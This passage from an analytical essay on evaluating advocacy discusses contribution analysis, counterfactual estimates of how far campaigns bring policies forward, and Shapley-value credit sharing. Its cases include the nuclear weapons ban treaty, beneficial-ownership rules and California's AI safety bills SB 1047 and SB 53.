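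On present evidence, the revised story would be that ICAN contributed to the treaty's adoption by promoting a ban that didn't need the nuclear-armed states and by organising support for it. Its work was part of a package that also included the Red Cross's humanitarian case, the three conferences, a group of determined governments, widespread frustration, and UN voting rules that let a majority proceed. ICAN very likely contributed, but it is much less certain that the package would have failed without it.

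### The treaty and the nuclear-armed states

The treaty entered into force in January 2021. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a report from the UN's news service, it had 75 states parties and 26 other signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. These 101 countries are a majority of the world's, but only two more than the 99 that Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) counted a year earlier. At least 21 of the 122 countries that voted for the treaty have therefore not signed it. Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* shows that since about three and a half years after it opened for signature, countries have joined it more slowly than they joined the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

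All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside the nuclear weapons ban treaty, as do NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026)). There are still more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the number to grow. The campaign group ICAN itself reports that the nuclear-armed states spent 19% more on these weapons in 2025 than in 2024 (*2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*).

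Arsenals might have grown even faster without the treaty, so these figures do not rule out an effect. But to credit the treaty with one, an evaluator would need evidence that it affected a nuclear-armed state's decisions, for example by leading that state to cancel a weapon or an ally to refuse to host one. The American warning to NATO allies shows that US officials feared such effects in 2016, but not that the effects occurred.

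Opponents claim that the treaty did harm. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports their argument that it is divisive and could undermine the NPT. The last three NPT review conferences all ended without consensus, but the first two failures had other causes. The first came in 2015, before the ban negotiations, and the second came in 2022, when Russia objected to language about a Ukrainian nuclear plant. An evaluator should demand the same standard of evidence for the opponents' claim as for ICAN's.

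The treaty's members have made some progress. At the review conference, they adopted a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. ICAN would need separate evidence to claim credit for these later decisions.

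### How this differs from a process-tracing verdict

Contribution analysis gives a broader account than process tracing, which tests one explanation against its rivals. It describes how several causes combined and gives a level of confidence in the part one of them played. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes the result as a plausible conclusion, reached after ruling out alternatives where warranted. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from an evaluation consultancy, recommends the method for questions about the roles different advocates played, but not for establishing attribution or calculating a return on investment. A donor therefore can't use the ICAN story to work out how much of the treaty was due to a grant.

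Process tracers try to write down their predictions before they see the evidence, whereas World Bank IEG says contribution analysts move back and forth between theory and evidence until the original theory of change has become an explanation of what happened. This is sensible when nobody knows at the start how a treaty came about, but the revised story then needs a new test.

Evaluators can provide one by using process tracing on the weakest links. Befani and Mayne proposed combining process tracing with contribution analysis in 2014. In this case, an evaluator could predict that if ICAN's idea was decisive, Austrian memos from before 2013 won't contain a plan for a ban without the nuclear powers, and later memos will cite campaigners' papers. Testing more than a few links this way would be expensive. Delahais and Toulemonde, both experienced practitioners, wrote in 2012 that they could not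 promise rigorous analysis of more than a few causal issues in one evaluation.

### Whether every active group contributed

Nearly all of ICAN's several hundred partners could point to a meeting, march or report that supported the treaty. If being active on the winning side counts as contributing, nearly all of them did, which doesn't help a donor decide whom to fund.

Mayne's brief makes this problem harder to avoid because it allows a "minimalist" version of the method, in which the evaluator checks only that the theory is sound and that the group delivered its outputs. His example is a vaccination programme, where earlier research has established that vaccines produce immunity. No comparable research establishes that a briefing paper produces a vote, so a minimalist analysis of advocacy mostly records what the group did. Nielsen and Lemire cite another scholar's suggestion that some evaluations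 are contribution analysis in name only, and World Bank IEG found that its own evaluators underused the method or applied it inconsistently.

Several evaluators have responded with explicit standards. World Bank IEG worked with experienced practitioners on its *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*. Nielsen and Lemire propose that evaluators identify the main alternative explanations, justify which links they test, and test them openly. *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) offers eight criteria for judging causal claims about a single case.

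The labels in Oxfam's protocol, from "crucial" to "absent", would mean more if evaluators defined them before looking at the evidence. One possible set of definitions is below.

| Rating | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Crucial | The other causes were in place but not enough until the group acted, and nobody else was likely to supply what it did |
| Important | The group changed a specific decision or text in a way that the main rival explanation can't account for |
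| Slight | Decision-makers used the group's work but could easily have got the same thing elsewhere |
| Absent | The decision came first, or the work never reached anyone who mattered |

The leading governments were crucial as a group by these definitions, since only states could sponsor the resolution, though any one of them was probably replaceable. ICAN's contribution was probably important, provided the idea of a ban without the nuclear powers did not start in a foreign ministry. A partner organisation that held a public exhibition would rate as absent unless it could show that the exhibition reached someone involved in the decision.

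Standards help only if the evaluator also looks hard for rival causes. In his 2019 article, Mayne gave external causes a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. That is reasonable for causes that worked alongside the advocate, but a mistake for causes that could have made the advocate's work unnecessary. The frustration of non-nuclear states, for example, doesn't make ICAN's work any less real, but an evaluator who ignored the Red Cross could easily credit ICAN with persuading governments that had already made up their minds.

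### Lessons from company-ownership rules

The Transparency and Accountability Initiative (TAI) is a group of funders that includes the Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations and the British foreign ministry. Its members support campaigns to make companies disclose their "beneficial owners", the real people who control or profit from them. TAI commissioned a study of eight successes, including public registers in the UK and Ukraine and new laws in the United States and Nigeria. *TAI Evaluation of Beneficial Ownership Policy Outcomes* (Sabarre, Bruno-van Vijfeijken and colleagues, 2021) describes the study's methods.

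The evaluators assessed contribution with a different method, outcome harvesting, which starts with a change that has happened and works backwards to see whether and how a programme contributed, instead of testing a theory of change link by link. They interviewed eight people from the funders and 36 grantees and outside stakeholders, four or five for each outcome, and surveyed 19 grantees. Grantees did not think the reforms could have been achieved without their own work and TAI's support.

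The design made a favourable answer likely. TAI's staff and an advisory group of its funders helped choose the eight outcomes, partly because it was reasonable to assume that the funders' money had made a difference. The study covered no failures, no other funders and no organisations outside TAI's network. The officials it included had been directly involved with the grantees' advocacy. Sabarre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for alternative explanations, and that grantees may have softened their criticism of the people who paid them. Participants also checked the case studies, which helps correct dates and names but is unlikely to reveal errors in an account they all share.

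One alternative explanation that deserved a test is the Panama Papers, a huge leak of offshore company records in 2016 that increased public pressure for disclosure. The study treats the leak as an opportunity that prepared grantees could use. That may be right, but an evaluator could check by comparing countries where the leak caused a similar scandal but TAI's grantees differed in how active they were. If governments acted just as often where the grantees were absent, much of the credit would shift from the grantees to the leak.

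The funders also wanted to know what each had contributed, but the evaluators struggled to work out even how much each had spent. Many grants covered an organisation's general costs, and others paid for wider work on corruption, of which company ownership was only one part. Flexible funding is often better for the grantee, so funders shouldn't abandon it just to make evaluation easier. But they could ask grantees to estimate once a year how they divided their time between campaigns.

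Sabarre and colleagues recommend that future evaluations include failures, outside funders, and public and private institutions. They also recommend checking what happens after a policy passes, which matters because two reforms on TAI's list have since been weakened. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the general public's right to access ownership registers, which the directive on the list had guaranteed. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the reporting that the US law on the list had introduced. TAI's grantees may well have contributed to both reforms, but a funder that still counts these reforms as full successes is overstating what the grantees achieved.

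## Estimating what would have happened anyway

Even if an evaluator concludes that ICAN contributed to the nuclear ban treaty, how much difference it made depends on what governments would have done without it. If they would have negotiated the same treaty a year later, the campaign gained one year, but if they would have waited another thirty years, it gained far more. Evaluators have to estimate what would have happened from indirect evidence.

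### Base rates and the 98 issues

A base rate is the share of similar proposals that governments adopt in a given period. The evaluator can use it as a starting probability, then update it with evidence about the particular case using Bayes' rule. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides a base rate for US federal policy. It comes from the project that Dür cites for its finding about money.

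Baumgartner and colleagues set out to study a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on, because the famous fights that accounts of lobbying often start from are unlikely to be typical. They drew organisations from the disclosure reports that lobbyists must file, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue they had dealt with. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, sorted the participants into 214 "sides" that each shared a goal, and followed every issue for four years.

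Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed by then, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13.

The side with more lobbying money, campaign contributions or members got its way on only about half the issues, and no measure of resources predicted the winner more than 56% of the time. This is partly because rich coalitions tend to attract rich opponents, and partly because rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side. When Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's resources with its opponents' and allowed for other factors, a large advantage raised the chance that a side seeking change would succeed within two years from 17% to 32%. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few top groups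 may still get what they want even if total spending on the two sides cancels out.

The president's administration mattered much more. The chance that existing policy would survive two years was 88% when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and 29% when it was. An evaluator should therefore find out what the government already wanted before asking how much the advocate spent.

Lobbyists were active on all 98 issues, so these base rates measure how often policy changes with advocacy, not how often it would change without it. If only one small group cares about a proposal, its chance without that group is probably much lower than these rates. The sample also leans towards issues involving Congress, so it is weak evidence of how often British officials rewrite a strategy. The chance of change may not be constant either. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years, or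 about 17% a year, but on only 10 of the remaining 68 in the next two, or about 8% a year.

### Plans, comparisons, forecasts and near misses

The government's plans before the advocacy began are often the best evidence of what it would have done anyway in a particular case. The promise to refresh the UK's biosecurity strategy, for example, predated the 2022 submissions. But governments delay or drop many plans, and an advocate may have prevented that. A plan may also result from earlier advocacy, in which case treating it as the starting point hides some of the advocate's influence.

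Comparing a country with a similar one where nobody campaigned can show what might have happened without advocates. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues suggest pairs of countries for this kind of comparison in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021). Chile and Japan are both rich, and both had suffered disasters that were severe by their own standards. Chile's score for disaster policy then rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale, while Japan's hardly moved. Advocates in Chile might explain the gap, but Japan may have had less left to do. Campaigns also cross borders, so an evaluator would struggle to find a suitable country that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) hadn't reached.

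Forecasts are most useful when someone records them before the outcome is known. A funder could ask independent forecasters for the probability that a government will adopt a proposal within three years, with and without the campaign. That would be better than letting campaigners estimate their own odds, as the oil shale campaign did. But only one of the two forecasts can be tested, because the campaign either happens or doesn't. A funder could partly fix this by collecting forecasts for campaigns it turns down and checking how often governments adopt those proposals anyway. This works only if the rejected campaigns resemble the funded ones and don't find money elsewhere.

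A near miss is a proposal that barely failed or barely passed. If a bill fell one vote short in one state and passed by one vote in another, the difference was probably luck, and the first state shows roughly what the second would have looked like without the law. The comparison fails if one side had some way of securing the last vote, and a single pair of states proves little. Supporters of the failed bill may also try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examined towns that voted on preserving land. It found no consistent pattern in how towns revised failed proposals, but voters seemed to respond well to the revisions.

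### After a disaster

In the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy change, which *The Perfect Storm* applies to a Mexican tobacco law, governments act when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. A disaster can create an opportunity for action by making a problem hard to ignore.

Disasters don't reliably lead governments to reform. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries and found that those with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve their disaster policies more than the others. Overall, 74% of the countries reported progress. The governments scored themselves, so some of that progress may have been empty promises, and the study covered only eight years, so it could have missed slow reforms. Evaluators still have a reason to ask for evidence that a disaster caused a reform, just as they would if an advocate were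 credited with it.

An advocate can be decisive when a policy window opens. Ministers who want to announce something within weeks will look for a ready plan, and there may be only one. If nobody has a plan, the opportunity can pass. *The Legislative Trajectory of Korea’s Nursing Act* describes windows that opened repeatedly over two decades. A 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS prompted discussion of nurses' roles, but COVID-19 was the main turning point on the way to a law.

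The same window can make an advocate redundant, because after a big enough shock officials start drafting their own plans, opposition parties demand action, and several organisations offer much the same plan. To judge whether this happened, an evaluator can count the usable plans that existed when the disaster struck and check whether officials had begun their own before the advocate approached them.

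### Bringing a policy forward

Advocates often talk as if a policy would never have existed without them. More often, they bring it forward. Suppose that a government adopts a policy now because of an advocate, and would otherwise have had a 10% chance of adopting it in each later year. There is a 10% chance that the advocate gained one year, a 9% chance of two years, an 8.1% chance of three, and so on. The average over all these possibilities is ten years. The general rule is:

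expected gain in years = 1 ÷ yearly chance of adoption without the advocate

If a policy had a 50% chance each year of passing without the advocates, they brought it forward by an expected two years. With a 1% chance, the expected gain is a hundred years, which for most purposes is the same as having caused the policy.

The actual wait could be much shorter or longer than the average. Even at 10% a year, the government would more likely than not have adopted the policy within seven years, but a small chance of a very long wait raises the average to ten. Uncertainty about the yearly chance also raises the average. An evaluator who thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely should expect a gain of six years, halfway between ten and two. Using the average chance of 30% would give only 3.3 years.

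A window changes the calculation because the yearly chance is high for a short time and then drops. In the invented case, suppose interest in the floods would have faded by the following year, leaving a 5% chance of a review in each later year. Missing the window would delay the review by an average of 20 years. If there was an 80% chance that the minister would have ordered the review that summer without the think tank, the expected gain from the think tank's paper is 20% of 20 years, or four years. If that chance was only 10%, because nobody else had a workable design, the expected gain is 18 years.

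### From years to value

Governments also repeal policies. An advocate's gain ends when the policy would have arrived anyway or when a government abolishes it, whichever comes first. If both have a constant chance each year, the expected gain becomes:

1 ÷ (chance of adoption anyway + chance of repeal − the two multiplied together)

This assumes that the two chances are independent, and that a government hostile enough to repeal the policy would also have permanently blocked it if it had not yet passed. To estimate the advocate's value, the evaluator multiplies the gain by the probability that, without the advocate, the policy would not have passed when it did, and then by the policy's annual value.

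That last number is the hardest to defend. If a pandemic would cost £1 trillion and a policy cuts the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000, the policy is worth £10 million a year. But nobody can measure a reduction that small, and an estimate ten times higher or lower would be just as defensible. The table uses £10 million throughout to show how the other assumptions affect the result. All the figures are illustrative.

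| Assumptions | Chance the advocate mattered | Yearly chance of adoption anyway | Yearly chance of repeal | Expected gain | Value of the advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 10% | 5% | 6.9 years | £21 million |
| Adoption soon anyway | 30% | 50% | 5% | 1.9 years | £6 million |
| Adoption unlikely | 30% | 2% | 5% | 14.5 years | £43 million |
| No risk of repeal | 30% | 10% | 0% | 10 years | £30 million |
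| High risk of repeal | 30% | 10% | 20% | 3.6 years | £11 million |
| Advocate less likely to matter | 10% | 10% | 5% | 6.9 years | £7 million |
| Pessimistic throughout | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1.7 years | £1.7 million |
| Optimistic throughout | 50% | 2% | 1% | 33.6 years | £168 million |

Most single changes move the result by a factor of two or three, but the optimistic total is about a hundred times the pessimistic one. The risk of repeal also limits how much an advocate can gain from promoting a neglected idea. Lowering the yearly chance of adoption from 10% to 2% would multiply the gain by five if there were no risk of repeal, but only doubles it when that risk is 5%.

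The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that campaigns for limits on lead in paint, has published a calculation of this kind. Malawi already had a limit but had never enforced it. In late 2020 LEEP tested paint on sale there and found high levels of lead, and officials promised to start enforcement. LEEP accepts that Malawi would have regulated lead paint eventually, and takes credit only for speeding it up. Its evidence that regulation would otherwise have come later was that officials hadn't known about the lead and no other group seemed to be working on it.

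LEEP (2021) guessed that it had brought enforcement forward by eight years, which implied a cost of $14 for each year of healthy life gained, or the equivalent in income. The cost would be $21 if LEEP had brought enforcement forward by only four years, and $12 if by twelve. Other guesses affected the result more. For example, LEEP assumed that paint caused 20% of children's lead exposure in Malawi, but at 5% the cost would rise to $48. Catastrophic-risk groups may likewise be less certain about how much good a policy does than about when it would have arrived without them.

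Assuming that a policy does the same amount of good every year can also mislead. Having a policy for two extra years matters a great deal if the danger peaks in those years, and fifty extra years matter little if new technology makes the policy obsolete after five.

### How long policies last

The formula also assumes that a rejected proposal keeps the same chance of passing every year. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, tested how well early decisions predict later policy, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). The study traced the history of more than 800 state policies put to referendums in the United States since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Proposals that just pass should be much like those that just fail, so if their later histories differ, the result of the vote is the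 likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Most of the failed proposals that were later adopted were adopted in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff attributes the pattern to people turning to other issues once a vote is over, with few coming back to reverse the result. The study found no sign that voters had changed their minds to fit the new policy.

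If every failed proposal had a 10% chance of passing each year, 88% of them would have passed within twenty years. In fact, fewer than 40% had passed even after a century. For policies like these, the simple formula can greatly understate what a narrow win achieves. If proposals that narrowly passed were always at least 40 percentage points more likely to be in force than those that narrowly failed, passing one would add an average of at least 40 years in force over the following century.

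The study measured whether a policy was operating, a stricter test than whether it was still written in law. California's voters narrowly banned same-sex marriage in 2008, and the courts later struck the ban down, but voters did not remove the wording from the state constitution until 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). An evaluator who checked only the text would have recorded several extra years of a ban that had no effect.

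The figures also describe the effect of winning a vote on a proposal already on the ballot, whereas a funder usually wants to know the effect of a campaign that might otherwise not exist. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign raises the later chance of the policy being in force by about 60 percentage points if nobody would have tried again. This estimate depends on the strong assumption that later attempts work as well as the first.

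### Strategies and agency rules

Much of what catastrophic-risk groups win is easier to undo than a state law. A new minister can shelve a strategy without a vote, and the UK government replaced its 2018 biosecurity strategy after only five years. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a 1997 legal opinion from the US Interior Department that limited how much land mining companies could use for processing ore. Officials under the next president rescinded it.

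Some agency rules do last. The same researchers tracked a rule on sulphur in petrol that environmentalists and carmakers both supported. Opponents made no serious attempt in Congress to repeal it, and the next administration extended it to diesel. Freitas-Groff also points to research showing that presidents seldom repeal executive orders, but that doesn't show whether another president would have issued the same order.

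Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of legislation. But proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which suggests that policies open to bargaining are less all-or-nothing than referendums. Government strategies are very open to bargaining. When a group gets a biosecurity council into a strategy, the government might otherwise have created a smaller one three years later. In that case, the forty-year figure would greatly overstate the group's effect.

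Fading attention may weaken a strategy, because officials stop using it once they forget about it, whereas a forgotten law stays in force. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is somewhere in between, because it legally requires a new assessment every ten years, but officials could comply with a thin report. For strategies and similar documents, evaluators would do better to estimate the yearly chance of reversal from what happened to earlier ones in the same government, and to count a policy as surviving only while officials are acting on it.

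### The charge of false precision

Critics of these calculations object that multiplying several guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. In a later model covering 13 countries, LEEP put the cost of a healthy year of life or its equivalent at $4.49, with a 90% interval from $0.78 to $12.93. LEEP discloses that it based the interval on its team's intuitive sense of uncertainty and that the interval leaves out the possibility that the model itself is wrong, but a donor may remember only the $4.49. The objection is stronger when a group assigns counterfactual percentages to its own wins, because it is free to choose flattering ones and has a motive to do so.

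The usual reply is that funders are guessing already. Suppose a funder gives £500,000 to a group seeking a policy worth £10 million a year, and could have put the money into other work that returns ten times its cost. The grant makes sense only if the group brings the policy forward by at least half a year in expectation, for example through a 10% chance of bringing it forward by five years. A funder who makes the grant is acting as if this were true, even without having written it down. Writing it down lets a colleague object that five years is too long, or that the government had already scheduled the policy.

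In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) generalize the calculation. They multiply the value of a change per unit of time by how long it lasts and by the share of that time due to the event in question. They argue that even quite rough estimates can be informative, because some events differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

That defence works better for some decisions than for others. A funder can't choose between two similar think tanks using an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But they can use it to rule out a campaign that would be a poor use of money even on the optimistic assumptions, and to see which assumption is most worth another week of research. A funder should therefore publish the inputs as ranges, round the answer heavily, and ask someone outside the campaign to estimate how soon the government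 would have acted anyway.

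## Dividing credit among several groups

Suppose three biosecurity groups campaign for the same law, and each tells its funder that the law would have failed without it. All three could be right. An evaluator estimates one group's counterfactual impact by imagining a world without that group but with the other two. Each estimate relies on a different imaginary world, so the three don't have to add up to 100%. Attribution shares always add up to 100% because they divide the credit for a single law.

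The best-known rule for calculating shares is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The evaluator imagines the contributors joining the campaign one at a time, and asks how much each adds to what the earlier ones could have achieved. The answer depends on the order, so the evaluator goes through every possible order and takes the average:

Shapley value = total value added over all orders ÷ number of orders

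If the outcome is whether a law passes, the contributor whose arrival makes it pass gets all the credit for that order of arrival.

### Three cases

Suppose the law needed all three groups. They can join in six orders, and the law passes only when the last one joins. Each group comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. But each has a counterfactual impact of 100%, so their impacts add up to 300%.

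If either of two groups could have gotten the law passed alone, the Shapley calculation gives all the credit to whichever joins first. Each group comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Neither group has any counterfactual impact, because the law would have passed with only the other group's work. A funder who added up the two counterfactual impacts would therefore conclude that the campaign achieved nothing.

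In the third case, only group A had access to the minister. Groups B and C each had a workable draft, and the minister needed just one. Passing the law therefore required A and either B or C.

| Order of joining | Who makes the law pass |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. Their counterfactual impacts are 100%, 0 and 0. These happen to add up to 100%, but they would be a poor way to divide the credit, because A could not have succeeded without a draft from someone.

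### The argument for Shapley values

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, have argued about double counting for years, partly because their organisations depend on one another. One group may persuade someone to donate, while a second recommends a charity and a third spends the money. If each reports the whole donation as its own impact, the same money appears three times. Some effective altruists think each figure is correct and the only mistake is to add them up.

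Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people should maximise their Shapley values rather than their counterfactual impact. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If both fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which is more than the 10 each would have from a separate project. But the joint project produces only 15 units in total, while the two separate projects would produce 20. Alice and Bob's Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so people maximising their Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

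The example is weaker than it looks because Alice's counterfactual impact is 15 only if Bob also funds the joint project. If she expects him to fund a separate one, her money would be wasted on the joint project, so counterfactual reasoning and the Shapley value lead her to the same choice. The problem is that Alice and Bob haven't talked to each other.

Sempere's case is stronger for shared harm. Suppose ten people each release a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage. None of them has counterfactual impact, because another release would have caused the same damage. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage, which is closer to how most people think about responsibility.

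The rule also has a mathematical appeal, because it is the only one with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; interchangeable contributors get equal shares; a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing; and a contributor's shares of two separate outcomes add up to its share of both together. But a rule can divide credit consistently and still be a poor guide to what to do next, so the post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* overstates the case when it calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative work.

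### Praise and funding

Critics of Sempere's proposal give an example in which a donor has $5,000 to spend. One programme would save three lives, but another donor will almost certainly fund it anyway. A second would save one life and has no other funder. A simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first programme and one for the second, so it favours the first, even though the donor's money would almost certainly save no extra lives there.

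Other people's existing commitments cause a similar problem. If Bob has irrevocably paid for half of the joint project, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. She should complete it, even though her Shapley value would be only 7.5. An evaluator can fix this by treating Bob's payment as given, but then Alice's Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

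The Shapley value is therefore better suited to sharing praise, as when three groups agree on how to describe a joint win to their donors. To decide whether to fund one more group, a funder should estimate that group's counterfactual impact on the next campaign. Suppose two groups each have an independent 60% chance of getting a law passed. If the first is already funded, funding the second raises the law's chance from 60% to 84%, a gain of 24 percentage points. The second group's Shapley value is 42 points, which would make the grant look much better than it is.

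Counterfactual figures can mislead funders too. If either of two grantees could have got a law passed without the other, each has zero counterfactual impact, but if a funder had cut both grants for that reason, the law would not have passed. A funder deciding about both grants has to estimate their combined impact.

### Who counts as a contributor

The shares also depend on whom the evaluator lists. In the third case, suppose A is a legislator's office. If the evaluator lists the legislator and a key member of staff separately, and the law needed both, each of them gets 5/12 of the credit. The shares of B and C fall from 1/6 to 1/12, although they did the same work. If B and C had instead presented themselves as one coalition, and the evaluator had counted the office as one contributor, the coalition would have received 1/2, more than the combined 1/3 that B and C would have received separately.

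Sempere found the same effect in an invented vaccination programme, where a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 extra people. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that were all necessary.

A funder whose grant kept a group running deserves part of the credit, but the funder and the group shouldn't both report all of it. One solution is to treat them as a single contributor, calculate its share, and divide that share between them. This leaves the other groups' shares unchanged.

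Earlier campaigners are harder to credit because the list of them has no natural end. The researcher who first described a danger may have been as necessary as the lobbyist who secured the last vote, and if an evaluator lists a hundred necessary contributors, each gets 1%. Evaluators could reasonably list only those who worked for the decision in question and mention earlier work as background. Others could choose a different cutoff, so anyone who publishes shares of credit should publish the list with them.

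### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 53 regulates developers of "frontier" AI models, the most powerful and expensive ones. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Senator Scott Wiener was the law's "author", California's term for the legislator who carries a bill. Outside groups that back a bill, and often help write it, are called its "sponsors".

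Wiener had tried a tougher bill the year before, SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down a dangerous model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists its co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group now usually called Encode. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

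The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reprints much of Newsom's veto message. Newsom objected that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models and was not based on evidence, but he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He then asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

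Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025 while "closely monitoring" the experts' work, according to a quotation in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The experts published their final report in June. Three weeks later, Wiener announced new disclosure rules for the largest companies in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* and said that the rules drew on the report.

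The timing makes it likely that the report influenced the bill, but many of its ideas were older. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for researchers. The experts may have contributed mainly by identifying which of these ideas Newsom would accept, or by giving him a respectable reason to sign a bill similar to the one he had vetoed.

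### The September cuts

Legislators narrowed SB 53 again a few days before the final votes. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes, including these.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Absent |
| Annual revenue at which the strictest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
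| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models that companies use internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Changes to who must comply | The Attorney General could make them | A state department can only recommend them |

The committee's staff wrote that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Official documents seldom attribute amendments so directly, so this is better evidence of influence than most advocates can offer. But it is evidence of the influence of the bill's opponents, and it doesn't show which opponent secured which change. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any revenue test, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too, so they are unlikely to be the source of the higher revenue threshold.

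The cuts also limit how much credit the experts can take for the final text. They had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, but the bill lost its audits and kept one such threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had also narrowed which workers the law protects.

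Anthropic, a leading AI developer, supported SB 53 and wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. This endorsement may have reassured legislators that companies could comply. It also suggests that the law changed little for these companies, except to make the practices harder to abandon later. OpenAI opposed SB 53. A Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, but Newsom had already signed it, so the comment is not evidence that Meta helped to pass it.

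The Assembly passed the final bill 57 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Wiener had already got a much tougher bill through both chambers, so an evaluator should look mainly at what changed the governor's decision.

### Who took the credit

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The same day, Economic Security California Action celebrated a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener, itself, Encode and the "Safe AI Project" (meaning the Secure AI Project, the bill's third sponsor) in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). The list leaves out the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill's predecessor, but not SB 53. KQED described Encode as one of the primary drivers of a coalition of more than 20 groups that had written to Newsom in support.

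Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, a press release from after the bill passed, prominently credits the governor's experts and describes the bill as enacting their recommendations. That may have been sincere, but the bill was then on Newsom's desk, and Wiener had good reason to present it as Newsom's own project. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also traces the law's approach to the experts' report. This account comes partly from Cuéllar, one of those colleagues, who helped to lead the expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

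Counting the organisations that supported the bill would not settle who deserves credit. The committee's analysis lists 56 registered supporters, including labour unions, parents' groups and the University of California. Three are "Encode", "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice", which appear to be one organisation. An evaluator who gave every entry an equal share of the credit would give Encode three shares.

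### What a calculation would require

Suppose an evaluator lists seven contributors to SB 53: Wiener, Newsom, the expert group, the three sponsors and Anthropic. A Shapley calculation requires the chance that the law would have passed under each of the 128 possible combinations of these contributors. We know the result only for the combination in which all seven took part.

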